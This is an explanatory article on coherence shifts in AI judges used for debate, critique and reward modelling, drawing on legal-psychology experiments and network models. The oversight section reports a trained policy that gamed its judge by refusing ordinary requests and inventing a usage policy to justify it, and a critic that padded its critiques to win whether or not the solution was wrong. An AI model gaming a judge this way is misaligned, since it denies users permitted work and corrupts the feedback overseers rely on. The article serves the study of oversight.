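# Coherence shifting in AI judges during debate, critique and reward modelling

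## AI judges and the problem of an early lean

An AI judge is a language model that reads arguments, critiques or answers and returns a verdict or a score. Developers use AI judges to compare chatbots, to check work that is too long or too difficult for people to check, and to provide feedback for training other models. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, gave the practice its usual name, LLM (large language model)-as-a-judge. They asked GPT-4, then a leading model, to choose between pairs of chatbot answers. Its choices matched human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. Many experiments use a person as the judge, so "judge" can mean a person or a model.

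A judge usually hears one side first and may start to favour it before the other has finished. Holyoak and Simon (1999), in *Bidirectional Reasoning in Decision Making by Constraint Satisfaction*, found that as students leaned towards a verdict in a difficult legal case, they changed their ratings of the individual arguments to fit it. Psychologists call this a coherence shift. Whether AI judges do the same matters because their verdicts increasingly determine what other models learn.

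### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way for a judge to supervise systems more capable than itself. Two AI agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements up to a limit, after which the judge picks the winner. One agent's gain is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The proposal depends on the claim that, in this game, lying is harder than refuting a lie.

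Suppose one model argues that faulty wiring caused a warehouse fire, and another argues that it was arson. If the first says that an inspector had complained about the fuse box, the second can ask whether anyone repaired it. The judge doesn't need to know anything about fires if the debate eventually reaches a point simple enough for the judge to settle.

Debate only works if the judge can abandon an early favourite. In an example from Irving and colleagues, two agents recommend a holiday. One proposes Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first agent objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes two weeks. Each statement changes which choice seems right to the judge. The debate therefore continues even if the judge feels ready to decide, because a judge who felt ready after hearing "Bali" would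 not yet know about the passport.

Experimenters can run a debate sequentially, so that the second debater sees the first one's speech before replying, or simultaneously, so that both write at once and see only the earlier rounds. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, chose simultaneous speeches, citing earlier evidence that the sequential form can favour the second speaker. A judge still has to read one speech before the other, so they also produced a version of each debate with the speeches swapped.

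### Critique

In critique, one model produces a piece of work and another model, or a second copy of the same one, lists the work's flaws. The judge then uses the list to evaluate the work. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models at OpenAI to criticise summaries. People who had these critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who worked alone.

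The method assumes that finding a fault is easier than doing the work. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) offers some support for this. In that paper, the old model GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only 15.7% of the questions correctly, yet its verdicts as a critic agreed with those of a far stronger model 95.3% of the time. Agreement with a better critic does not quite show that the critiques were right.

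Critique fixes the order of the evidence more firmly than debate does, because a critique has to come after the report it criticises. Suppose a model's report blames a warehouse fire on the wiring, and a critic objects that the report leaves out a trace of solvent on the floor. The judge reads the complete case for the wiring before it reads about the solvent.

The same arrangement appears in current training experiments. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) had one model both solve mathematics problems and criticise the solutions. A weaker model acted as judge, reading the solution first, then the critique and, in some runs, a rebuttal from the solver. Critiques and rebuttals could be no longer than 150 words, while the solution had no limit. The critic therefore spoke second and had less room, though for a good reason discussed below.

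### Reward modelling

A reward model gives an answer a numerical score. Training then adjusts another model, called the policy, to produce answers with higher scores. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers and the reward model learns to predict their preferences. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), an AI judge supplies the preferences or the scores. Irving and colleagues already expected that a trained predictor would judge most debates in place of a person, because human time is expensive.

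The scores can take several forms. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, mostly used pointwise scoring, in which the judge gives each answer a whole number from 0 to 9. The reward was the average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability that the judge assigned to each:

s = Σ x · p(x)

A judge that puts 60% on a score of 7 and 40% on a score of 8 therefore gives a reward of 7.4. In pairwise scoring, the judge compares two answers instead. Judgments of debates and critiques can also be turned into rewards. Kenton and colleagues sampled their judge eight times on each problem, and if six of the votes went to the solver, the solver received 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

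Evidence can arrive in sequence here too, though this is less obvious because a single answer has no opponent. A pairwise judge reads one answer before the other, and some reward models also produce their scores in sequence. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), the reward model marks an answer on several criteria within one structured output. Language models write from left to right, so if such a model marks the fire report for accuracy, then completeness, then clarity, it can already see the first two marks when it gives the third.

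The design of the models also gives reason to expect order to matter. Most language models are transformers with a causal mask, so each token (a word or part of a word) can draw only on the tokens before it. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) gives a mathematical argument that this mask biases deep networks towards early text, because later layers build on representations that already contain information from the early tokens. In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) included more of the architecture and often obtained a U-shaped profile, in which the beginning and end of a text have more influence than the middle. Neither theory predicts a coherence shift, because both concern how much influence a passage has, and a passage can strongly influence a verdict without changing how the judge assesses any other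 passage.

### Six arguments about a fire

A judge's lean is the side it favours before it has seen all the evidence. A coherence shift is a change in how the judge rates separate pieces of evidence that makes those ratings better fit its lean or verdict.

To detect a coherence shift, an experimenter needs the judge to rate the same arguments twice. Suppose that a judge first rates six arguments as unrelated questions, each about a different building. For example, it rates how strongly an unlocked door suggests arson, from 0 to 10. At this stage it has no side to favour. Later it reads all six as a single case about the warehouse, with the arguments for wiring first. After three of them it leans towards wiring. It reads the rest, gives its verdict for wiring, and rates the six arguments again. The ratings below are made up.

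| Argument | Supports | Rating alone | Rating after the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| An inspector had complained about the fuse box | Wiring | 6 | 8 |
| A neighbour saw the lights flicker that evening | Wiring | 5 | 6 |
| The fire burned deepest along the wall with the cables | Wiring | 4 | 7 |
| The owner had raised the insurance a month earlier | Arson | 5 | 2 |
| A side door was unlocked | Arson | 6 | 5 |
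| A laboratory found a trace of solvent on the floor | Arson | 4 | 2 |

At the start, the wiring and arson arguments both average 5. Afterwards, the wiring arguments average 7 and the arson arguments 3. The close case now looks easy, although the judge has received no new information about the insurance or the solvent.

The ratings also moved together. An insurance policy has no bearing on whether a neighbour saw lights flicker, but the rating of one argument fell as the other rose. Simon and Read (2023), in *Toward a General Framework of Biased Reasoning*, explain that experimenters choose items with almost no logical connection, so that a joint movement most likely comes from the conclusion the items now share. According to Simon (2004), in *A Third View of the Black Box*, the facts shape the conclusion, which in turn changes how the judge sees the facts. A judge who leaned towards arson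 could start from the same six ratings and end with roughly the reverse of the last column.

Some re-rating is reasonable, because a judge with strong independent grounds for blaming the wiring has some reason to trust the neighbour more. A formal test is needed to determine how much is too much, because the table alone doesn't show this.

Coherence shifts are easy to confuse with order effects. An order effect is a change in the verdict caused only by the order in which the judge receives the evidence. For example, a judge shows an order effect if it blames a fire on wiring or arson depending on which side argues first. A lean followed by a coherence shift can produce an order effect, but so can other processes. A coherence shift might also occur without an order effect, if the judge leaned towards wiring from the outset and shifted its ratings in the same way under either order.

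Four other biases are similar to coherence shifting. Position bias is a preference for an answer or a speaker because of its place in the prompt, and a judge can have it without changing its rating of any argument. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) defines anchoring as a pull towards the first information received, even when it is irrelevant. Anchoring can keep a verdict near its starting point while the rating of each later argument stays the same. Recency bias gives more weight to whatever came last, so it helps the side that closes, whereas an early lean would help the side that opens. Deference to an authority depends on the supposed source of an answer, whereas a coherence shift depends on the judge's own emerging view. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), for example, AI judges favoured answers with a "human" label and never mentioned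 the label in their explanations.

### Why it would matter for oversight

The judge has heard the case for wiring and leans that way when the arson side brings up the solvent. Taken alone, the solvent was worth 4, but this judge gives it 2. If every reply is discounted like this, the side that wins the opening could win the case, and a true answer that depends on a rebuttal would start at a disadvantage. This would be especially awkward for debate, because a refutation has to come after the lie it answers.

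In 2018, Irving and colleagues raised the related question of whether any argument could change the mind of a judge who already believed a false opening statement. They suggested remedies such as a majority vote among several judges. They were concerned with beliefs that the judge brings to the debate, but a lean could also form during the debate in a judge who began with no opinion.

Training could make the problem worse, because policies readily learn to exploit whatever a judge overvalues. In early runs without word limits, Kenton and colleagues saw their critic write longer and longer critiques until it won on almost every problem, whether or not the solution was wrong. They added the limits because the judge favoured longer critiques. Liu, Yu and colleagues trained a small model against a reasoning judge, and it learned to refuse requests, invent a usage policy that the request supposedly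 broke, and declare the refusal appropriate. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, this model beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time on a public test of creative writing. If AI judges do settle early and mark down what follows, training would presumably also reward good openings, whether or not they were true.

This is still a hypothesis, and the main result of Kenton and colleagues counts against its strongest form. A judge who read a critique as well as the solution stayed accurate for longer during training than a judge who saw only the solution, and the policy's best accuracy rose from 72.6% to 74.7%. A critic who speaks second can evidently still change verdicts. However, these were mathematics problems, where an objection may point to an error that the judge can check, and there is less to check in a dispute about motives or priorities.

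Other results on openings are mixed. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues had 369 people judge debates about detective stories, and the judges were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The study used only four stories and never varied the speaking order within a story, so the gap may reflect a large advantage for the opening speaker, or the two stories in which the true side opened may have been easier. The earlier evidence that Carro and colleagues cite suggests an advantage for the second speaker. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), AI judges in one group of 982 cases erred in 16.9% of full debates and in 18.0% of debates that stopped after the opening speeches. The difference may be small because the judges had already made up their minds, or because the later speeches added little.

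All these experiments count verdicts, which cannot reveal a coherence shift on their own because a judge that never re-rated the evidence could return the same ones. Verdicts also don't show how the judge assessed the evidence against them. In one experiment in *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), AI judges listed the evidence for and against a claim before ruling on it, and they could decline to pick a side. On most of the claims where they overrode conflicting evidence, they had listed that evidence themselves in the same exchange. Such a list shows that the judge noticed the counterevidence, but not whether it rated that evidence lower than it would have before favouring a side. To find that out, researchers have to collect the judge's ratings both before and after it favours a side.

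## Experiments on people who weigh conflicting evidence

Psychologists have collected before-and-after ratings since the 1950s. In the standard procedure, people rate several options one at a time, choose between pairs of them, and then rate them all again. The ratings of the two options in a pair usually move further apart, according to Lee and Holyoak (2024), who treat this as a kind of coherence shift. These experiments have limited bearing on disputes because people rate the options, not the arguments for them. Much of the research on arguments uses a court case, which is closer to what an AI judge has to deal with.

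### A libel case

Holyoak and Simon wrote a fictional lawsuit for their experiments. Smith, a shareholder in a software company called Quest, posts a negative message about it on an investors' bulletin board. The share price collapses and Quest goes bankrupt. It then emerges that Quest had been secretly developing a product that might have saved it, and the company sues Smith for libel.

The two sides disagree on six points:

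- whether the message was well founded
- whether the message or bad management ruined the company
- whether Smith acted out of spite or to protect other investors
- whether he broke a company rule about notifying the management first
- whether the law should regulate speech on the Internet
- whether the Internet is more like a newspaper, which libel law covers, or a telephone system, which it doesn't

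Fifty-four students first rated, from −5 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), statements that raised these points as separate questions about other people and companies. After a few minutes on an unrelated task they read the case, some with Quest's arguments first and some with Smith's. They then gave a verdict and rated the arguments again. Holyoak and Simon converted the ratings into a score for each point, with positive numbers favouring Quest. Their main analysis left out six students who changed sides during the experiment.

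The remaining students split almost evenly, 26 for Quest and 22 for Smith, yet three quarters of them rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. The two groups' average scores were 0.37 and −0.20 before they read the case, and 1.42 and −1.56 afterwards. The gap grew from about 0.6 points to 3, and ratings on all six issues moved towards the verdict each group chose. In a smaller replication with a week between the first ratings and the case, the gap still grew from almost nothing to about 2 points.

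A wider gap doesn't prove that the verdict changed the ratings, because the first questions concerned other companies. Students might have found different arguments convincing in the Quest case and decided accordingly. If so, a student's opinions on separate points should have been largely unrelated, but after the verdict they were closely related. The six points and the verdict make 21 pairs, of which two had a significant positive correlation before the case and 20 did afterwards. The correlation between the two comparisons changed most. At first, students who thought the Internet resembled a newspaper were, if anything, slightly more likely to think it resembled a telephone system too (a correlation of 0.28). After the verdict the correlation was −0.65, so students who accepted one comparison tended to reject the other.

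One early opinion, on whether to regulate the Internet, did predict the verdict. Students who later decided for Quest had been more in favour of regulation, with an average rating of 1.96, compared with −1.09 for those who decided against Quest. Holyoak and Simon suggest that for some students this opinion led to the other changes.

A third experiment gives better evidence about causes because it randomly assigned what the students read about Smith's past. Half of the 64 students read that he had a record of constructive criticism, and half read that he had a record of harming and libelling companies. Quest won 28% of the verdicts in the first group and 78% in the second. Smith's past bears directly on his motive, but the scores on the other points changed too. The two groups started almost level on those points, but the first group's score went from 0.01 to −0.71 and the second group's went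 from −0.27 to 0.93.

Some of that movement is reasonable. If Smith has libelled companies before, a reader has grounds to doubt that this message was true. His past has no bearing on whether the Internet resembles a newspaper, so a change in that judgement would be the most telling, but the evidence was weakest here. Taken separately, the differences on the newspaper comparison and on regulating speech were not statistically significant (p = 0.12 and 0.28). Holyoak and Simon also compared several statistical models of the results, and a model in which Smith's record acted through his motive and then the verdict fitted better than models in which it directly damaged the credibility of several of his arguments. With 64 students, that result is suggestive but not conclusive.

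The same students then judged a dispute over employees' bonuses at an Internet company. One side compared the company to a newspaper and the other to a telephone company. Students who had read about the bad Smith tended to favour whichever side used the newspaper comparison, even on the separate question of who deserved the credit for the company's profits. The effect was small. Holyoak and Simon estimated that a change of one standard deviation in Smith's record moved opinions about credit by 0.04 of a standard deviation, and the verdicts in the second case did not differ significantly.

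Similar shifts appear outside the courtroom. *Construction of Preferences by Constraint Satisfaction* (Simon, Krawczyk and Holyoak, 2004) reports an experiment in which people chose between two job offers. A single attribute that decisively favoured one offer changed how people rated the other attributes, and ratings also shifted when neither offer had a decisive advantage. *The Coherence Effect* (Simon, Stenstrom and Read, 2015) reports that manipulating readers' emotions towards a person in a story also changed their interpretation of the facts to match.

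### Before or after the decision

Leon Festinger's 1950s theory of cognitive dissonance holds that people start to re-evaluate their options only once they have committed to one. On this theory, people would change their ratings only after giving a verdict, to justify it, so the change could not have influenced the verdict.

To test whether the shift depends on committing to a verdict, Holyoak and Simon told 30 of the students in their first experiment to hold off their verdict until another judge had ruled on a related case. While they waited, the students said which side they currently preferred and rated the arguments. Most of the shift in their ratings had already happened. Because stating a preference might itself feel like a commitment, Simon, Pham and colleagues (2001), in *The Emergence of Coherence Over the Course of Decision Making*, had half of their students rate the arguments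 before stating any preference, and found the same shift.

They then ran a second experiment in which students read the case believing that they only had to memorise it. In a third, some students expected to explain the arguments to another student, some to receive more information later, and some to judge. After the middle set of ratings, those who had not expected to judge learned that they would have to give a verdict. The table shows the gap between the average scores of students who decided for Quest and those who decided for Smith.

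| What students expected to do | Before the case | After reading it | After the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge the case | 0.80 | 2.23 | 2.55 |
| Memorise the arguments | 0.77 | 2.18 | 2.67 |
| Explain the arguments, receive more information, or judge | 0.32 | 2.03 | 2.50 |

Most of the change came before the verdict in every experiment, and the three groups in the last row did not differ from each other. Trying to understand a dispute seems to be enough to cause the change. Another 25 students answered the first set of questions twice without reading the case, and their ratings did not shift, so repetition alone does not explain the result.

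These experiments are limited as evidence about an early lean because the students had read the whole case before they gave the middle ratings. Their ratings moved before they committed themselves, but not necessarily while they were still receiving evidence. Many had probably made up their minds in private, since only 17 of the 341 students in the three experiments went on to give a verdict against the side they had said they preferred.

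People who change sides show whether ratings stay with the first favourite or follow the new one. *The Redux of Cognitive Consistency Theories* (Simon, Snow and Read, 2004) found that when participants changed their preferred decision in a factually complex legal case, their evaluation of the facts changed to fit the new decision. The six students who changed sides in Holyoak and Simon's first experiment were less consistent. The three who moved to Quest re-rated the arguments in its favour, but the three who moved to Smith ended up with ratings that still favoured Quest.

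Six people are too few to settle the question. If the larger result holds, a judge can still abandon its first impression after a coherence shift, and its ratings will then support the new side just as firmly.

### Evidence that arrives one piece at a time

The psychologist J. Edward Russo and colleagues studied a closely related tendency, which they called information distortion, by tracking decisions as they developed. As Simon and colleagues describe the method, people learn about two competing products, such as backpacks, one feature at a time, and rate how favourable each feature is. A control group rates the same features without linking them to particular products, so its members have no favourite and their average rating for each feature serves as a neutral baseline. Distortion is the difference between that baseline and the rating from someone who already has a favourite.

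In the warehouse fire example, a control group that knows nothing about the fire might rate a trace of solvent at 4 out of 10 as a sign of arson. If people who currently blame the wiring rate it at 3 and people who currently suspect arson rate it at 5, those two groups have each distorted their rating by one point towards the explanation they favour.

Russo and colleagues found that people consistently rated features of the product they preferred better and features of its rival worse. This happened even when people were shown two products but not asked to choose. The distortion continued after a decision, but it was smaller than before.

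The method suits debate and critique better than the libel experiments do, because it collects each rating while the evidence is incomplete. Nobody rates the same item twice, so people cannot adjust a second answer to agree with the first. However, the method compares different people, so it cannot show how any one person's assessment changed. Stopping to rate every item may also encourage people to pick a favourite sooner.

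*Information search, coherence effects, and their interplay in legal decision making* (Mischkowski, Glöckner and Lewisch, 2021) adapted the step-by-step approach to criminal cases. Its 315 participants judged three cases with 12 pieces of evidence each, and chose which piece to read next. After each piece, they rated how strongly it suggested guilt or innocence, and then how likely they thought it was that the defendant had committed the crime. A participant's current belief strongly predicted the rating of the next piece. Going from certainty of innocence to certainty of guilt corresponded to an increase of about 40 points out of 100 in that rating, and the relationship was similar throughout each case.

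Mischkowski and colleagues had no group that rated the evidence without holding a view of the case, so part of this relationship may reflect stable differences between people. Someone quick to suspect others would give high ratings to both the defendant's guilt and the next piece of evidence, even if neither rating influenced the other. Russo's control group reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, since people who read features generously may also come to favour the product that has them.

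More surprisingly, when labels allowed participants to choose deliberately what to read, they tended to pick evidence against their current belief. Fewer than one in five stopped before seeing all the evidence in any of their three cases. Even so, their ratings followed their beliefs.

### Recency alongside a coherence shift

In *Defendant Should Have the Last Word*, Engel, Glöckner and Timme (2017) tested the prediction that an early lean helps the side that goes first, and found the opposite.

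In the case used by Engel and colleagues, a company accuses an employee called Hans of stealing money from its safe. Participants first rated the main facts in unrelated, everyday settings. They then read the evidence on a screen, one piece at a time, with no way to go back, and rated the facts again after their verdict. Halfway through the evidence, about half had to give an interim verdict. The researchers expected this to strengthen any early lean and so give earlier evidence more influence (a primacy effect).

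The first study had 221 participants. Those who read the incriminating evidence first gave a lower final estimate of the probability of guilt than those who read the evidence in a mixed order. Their verdicts differed in the same direction, but not significantly. The second study, with 332 participants, added a group who read the exonerating evidence first. The table gives the figures from a statistical model of the participants who stated an interim verdict.

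| Order of evidence | Leaned towards guilt halfway | Final estimate that Hans was guilty | Voted to convict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incriminating first | 60.5% | 53.3% | 32.6% |
| Mixed | 26.7% | 59.5% | 45.0% |
| Exonerating first | 11.9% | 64.1% | 57.6% |

The group most inclined to convict halfway through was the least inclined at the end. Having to state an interim verdict did not change the effect of order. But among people who read the evidence in the same order, those who leaned towards guilt halfway gave final estimates about 24 points higher than those who leaned towards innocence. The interim verdict may have influenced them, or they may only have found the case against Hans more convincing all along.

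Coherence shifts also appeared in both studies, with ratings of the evidence moving towards the verdict by an average of 0.42 points in the first and 0.57 in the second, on a scale from −5 to 5. The groups' ratings in the libel case had moved by more than a point on a scale with the same range, but the cases and scoring were different. The size of the shift did not depend on the order of the evidence or on whether participants gave an interim verdict. The shifts also did not account for the effect of order on judgments, although they had in earlier research on consumer products and risky choices.

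Recency and a coherence shift can easily occur together. The latest evidence may decide which side wins, and people may then adjust their ratings to favour that side. Reversing the order of the evidence would then change the direction of many people's shifts but not their size. Participants may also have given some evidence less weight halfway through and restored that weight when they changed their minds. Engel and colleagues could not have detected this, because they collected ratings only at the beginning and the end. Their result therefore counts against the idea that an early lean usually decides the verdict, but it does not show how people treated each piece of evidence along the way.

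Most other experiments that vary the order of evidence within a legal case also find recency (later evidence has more influence), although a few find primacy (earlier evidence does). In *Law and order effects* (2021), 407 law students read a murder case followed by incriminating and exonerating evidence in various orders. Later evidence had more influence on their ratings of the suspect's guilt, but the order had no effect on how many of them would convict. Interim verdicts have no consistent effect either. Engel and colleagues describe two older experiments in which mock jurors made tentative judgments as they went. One found clear primacy and the other found recency. Judging may itself also bias people, an effect that Wojciechowski, White and colleagues call an evaluation bias in *Order Effects and the Evaluation Bias in Legal Decision Making*.

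### Eye movements and stated probabilities

All these experiments rely on people's reports of how much an argument matters to them. *What the Judge Argues is Not What the Judge Thinks* (Engel and Rahal, 2020) compared such reports with eye movements. In the legal case it used, a driver speeds through a village, brakes to save a cat, loses control and hits an oil tank. The tank's owner wants €45,000, which would bankrupt the driver. In the second of two studies, 60 students acted as judges and 51 as attorneys for the owner. They rated the weight of eight considerations, four for each side, before they knew their role and again after their decision. An eye tracker recorded where they looked while they made up their minds.

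The attorneys' ratings shifted towards their client, and most of the clear changes among the 14 judges who awarded full damages went the same way. The 46 judges who awarded less showed only two clear changes. They gave more weight to the tank standing above ground and less to the driver's wish to save the cat, although both facts helped him. Perhaps a compromise leaves less need for a coherence shift, because neither side has to be wholly right.

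Engel and Rahal then tried to predict who would award or request full damages. Their predictions were right about 77% of the time using the second set of ratings and 75% using eye movements. Yet the changes in ratings were essentially uncorrelated with where people had looked. They conclude that reaching a decision and presenting it to others are separate mental activities. While deciding, people also have to examine the arguments against the choice they are about to make, and their later ratings serve more as a justification.

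The predictions are less impressive than they seem because they also used each participant's role. By Engel and Rahal's figures, guessing that every attorney would request full damages and every judge would award less would have been right for 84 of the 111 participants (76%). Without the role, accuracy fell to 69% using the ratings, 62% using the number of times people looked at each consideration, and 59% using how long they looked. Eye movements are also an ambiguous measure of weight, since someone may look at an argument for a long time because it is persuasive or because it is hard to dismiss.

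The missing correlation means that ratings given after the verdict may reflect the case a judge would make for the decision, rather than the weight each argument had while the judge was deciding. The middle ratings in the libel experiments make it unlikely that people re-rate arguments only to defend a verdict, but those ratings were also self-reports. The same doubt will apply to scores that a language model writes out for each argument.

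Verdicts can also be insensitive to the strength of the evidence for reasons that have little to do with re-rating. Several facts in the theft case include explicit numbers, such as how certain an eyewitness was, so experimenters can change the probability of guilt without changing the story. In *Can We Trust Intuitive Jurors?*, Glöckner and Engel (2013) found that even massive changes in the stated probabilities did not affect conviction rates. In the version that Engel and colleagues later used, the numbers implied a probability of guilt above 99.9%, but the average estimates in the table above lie between 53% and 64%.

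Participants may have discounted the numbers to suit their verdict, or never worked out what the numbers implied. Conviction rates alone cannot distinguish between these explanations. Participants did respond to the standard of proof, which Glöckner and Engel also varied. Conviction rates changed in the intended direction when the instructions asked for proof beyond a reasonable doubt instead of a preponderance of the evidence, and coherence shifts did not undermine this effect.

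Findings differ on whether the strength of the evidence affects the shifts. In an earlier version of the same research, Engel and Glöckner (2008) reported that the stated probabilities influenced the size of the shifts. Simon, Snow and Read had found the same pattern of shifts with stronger and weaker evidence, even though the strength of the evidence changed how many people chose each verdict.

### How long the shifts last

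Most of these experiments end soon after the verdict. The week's delay in Holyoak and Simon's replication came before the students read the case, so it cannot show how long a shift lasts. In two later experiments on choices, people repeated the task after six to eight weeks. Their preferences had returned to near their original levels by then, but shifted again to support the second choice, whether or not it was the same as the first.

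The shifts therefore seem to be a temporary effect of deciding rather than a lasting change of opinion. They matter just as much for a verdict, because the judge gives it while the shift is in force. A judge who returns to a case much later might be able to assess the evidence afresh, although the new decision would bring a new shift.

People may not notice that their ratings have changed. In Holyoak and Simon's third experiment, students tried to recall their first ratings about half an hour after giving them. Those who had decided for Smith remembered an average score of −0.81, when it had been −0.34. Those who had decided for Quest remembered 0.16 instead of −0.10. Both groups remembered starting closer to their final position than they had, so asking people only afterwards what they used to think will underestimate the shift.

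## How to tell a coherence shift from rational updating

A judge that favours one side may have good reason to re-rate some of the evidence. To distinguish this from a coherence shift, we need precise models of both how a coherence shift happens and how a rational judge would treat the same evidence.

### The constraint-satisfaction network

Holyoak, Simon and their colleagues explain coherence shifts with a constraint-satisfaction network. Each claim in a dispute is a node with an activation between −1 (completely rejected) and 1 (completely accepted). Positive links join claims that support each other, and negative links join claims that compete. Simon and Holyoak (2002), in *Structural Dynamics of Cognition*, stress that the links work in both directions. If a trace of solvent supports a verdict of arson, the verdict supports the solvent evidence just as strongly. Activation spreads along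 all the links at once, round after round, until the activations stop changing.

The best-known network of this kind is ECHO, a program that the philosopher Paul Thagard wrote to model how scientists choose between theories. Thagard (1997), in *Probabilistic Networks and Explanatory Coherence*, sets out its rules. A hypothesis has a positive link to the evidence it explains, and a negative link to any rival that explains the same evidence. Observations also have a link to a special unit whose activation is always 1, which gives them some credibility of their own. In each round, the program adds up the input to every node j from its neighbours, multiplying each neighbour's activation a by the weight w of the link:

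net_j = Σ w_ij · a_i

It then updates the node's own activation, where θ is a decay rate that pulls every node back towards zero:

a_j(new) = a_j · (1 − θ) + net_j · (1 − a_j), if net_j is positive

a_j(new) = a_j · (1 − θ) + net_j · (a_j + 1), otherwise

The last term shrinks as a node nears the limit it is moving towards, so activations stay between −1 and 1. Thagard chose weights of 0.04 for positive links and −0.06 for negative ones, with a decay of 0.05, after running most of his main examples 1,000 times with different values. If the positive links are too strong, activation can circulate without settling.

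Holyoak and Simon used a variant of ECHO to simulate one imaginary student in the libel case. The student began with twelve weak opinions, with activations from −0.28 (for the claim that the law should regulate speech on the Internet) to 0.18. Holyoak and Simon then linked each argument to the verdict it supported. After fifty rounds of updating, the verdict for Smith had an activation of 0.92, and the network strongly accepted all of his arguments and rejected all of Quest's. Updating was partly random, so other runs of the same network could end with the opposite verdict and the opposite ratings.

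Holyoak and Simon chose the links themselves and did not try to fit their data, so the simulation shows only that such a network can produce the pattern. A later case about a student accused of cheating provides some quantitative support. Simon and Read report a correlation of 0.68 between the activations in a network model of that case and participants' average ratings.

### Four nodes settling on a verdict

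A four-node model of the warehouse fire shows how a verdict changes the evidence. The nodes are an inspector's complaint about the fuse box, a trace of solvent, the wiring verdict and the arson verdict. As in Holyoak and Simon's simulation, the link between each piece of evidence and its verdict has a weight of 0.10, the link between the two verdicts has a weight of −0.20, and the decay is 0.05. The special unit's link to the complaint has a weight of 0.02, and its link to the solvent has a weight of 0.01. The complaint and the solvent are not linked.

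Without the verdicts, the complaint's activation settles at 0.29 and the solvent's at 0.17. These numbers stand in for ratings given in isolation. When the verdicts are connected, both start at zero. In the first round, the wiring verdict receives 0.10 × 0.29, or about 0.03, and the arson verdict receives about 0.02. From the second round onwards, each verdict also lowers the other's activation and passes activation back to its own evidence.

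| Round | Fuse-box complaint | Solvent | Wiring verdict | Arson verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 20 | 0.46 | 0.05 | 0.49 | −0.35 |
| 30 | 0.59 | −0.28 | 0.75 | −0.70 |
| Settled | 0.67 | −0.59 | 0.82 | −0.82 |

Acceptance of the solvent evidence changes little during the first ten rounds. Once the arson verdict turns negative, it lowers that acceptance until evidence that looked mildly convincing in isolation is firmly rejected. The special unit's input stays constant, and the complaint cannot affect the solvent evidence directly, so the entire drop comes through the verdicts.

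The outcome also depends on the order of the evidence. If the solvent enters ten rounds before the complaint, the arson verdict is already ahead when the complaint enters. The network then settles on arson at 0.82, and the complaint falls from 0.29 to −0.55, even though it was stronger than the solvent in isolation.

Simon and Read measure the coherence of a network by multiplying each link's weight by the activations at its two ends, then adding up the results. In this example coherence rises from 0.007 to 0.245 when both pieces of evidence enter together, and to 0.227 when the solvent enters first. An early lean can therefore keep the network at a verdict slightly less coherent than the alternative. Engel and colleagues expected this primacy effect in the theft case but found recency instead, so a network this simple can't fully explain how people handle evidence that arrives in sequence.

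The same kind of network predicts that people's trust in a source changes as they decide. Glöckner, Betsch and Schindler (2008), in *Coherence Shifts in Probabilistic Inference Tasks*, tested this by asking people to choose between two holiday regions using several weather forecasts. According to a popular theory of such choices, the "take the best" heuristic, people follow the forecaster they trust most, ignore the others, and trust each forecaster the same amount throughout. In simulations of the network, trust in the best forecaster fell when the other forecasts outweighed its own and rose when its forecast prevailed. The researchers measured people's trust before and after the choice in one experiment and during it in two others, and found shifts of this kind both for weather forecasts and for questions about which of two cities is larger.

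It is less clear that these people made a mistake, because someone who sees several good forecasters contradict a favourite has reason to trust the favourite a little less.

### A rational judge and a doubtful witness

Letting a conclusion influence how the evidence is assessed can be rational. Thagard compared ECHO with the networks of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which obey the laws of probability. The links in Pearl's networks point only from causes to effects, but support spreads along them in both directions. Thagard regarded ECHO as an efficient approximation to this kind of reasoning. His simulation of the dispute between Copernicus and Ptolemy had 143 propositions. A probabilistic version would have needed 45,348 conditional probabilities, and ECHO's weights could supply only 469 of them.

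A drawback of the approximation is that ECHO can count the same evidence more than once. In the fire example, the complaint raises confidence in the wiring verdict, which raises confidence in the complaint, which raises confidence in the verdict again. A judge who follows Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability given new evidence, counts each piece of evidence once.

A Bayesian judge thinks a defendant is guilty with probability 0.8. The judge also thinks there is a 0.5 chance that the witness about to speak is reliable and will tell the truth, and that otherwise the witness will answer at random. The table shows what the judge should expect in 1,000 such cases.

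| Witness says | Cases | Defendant guilty | Witness reliable | Probability of guilt | Probability witness is reliable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Innocent" | 350 | 200 | 100 | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| "Guilty" | 650 | 600 | 400 | 0.92 | 0.62 |
| Either | 1,000 | 800 | 500 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Suppose the witness says "innocent". The judge's probability of guilt falls from 0.8 to 0.57, and its estimate of the witness's reliability falls from 0.5 to 0.29. Both changes follow from the laws of probability, even though trusting a witness less for contradicting the judge's initial leaning looks just like a coherence shift.

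The size of the change depends on the judge's initial lean. After the same testimony, a judge who starts at 0.5 leaves the witness's reliability at 0.5, while a judge who starts at 0.2 raises it to 0.62. An experimenter comparing them would find that judges trusted the witness more the better the testimony fitted their own view, but re-rating the witness in this way doesn't prove bias.

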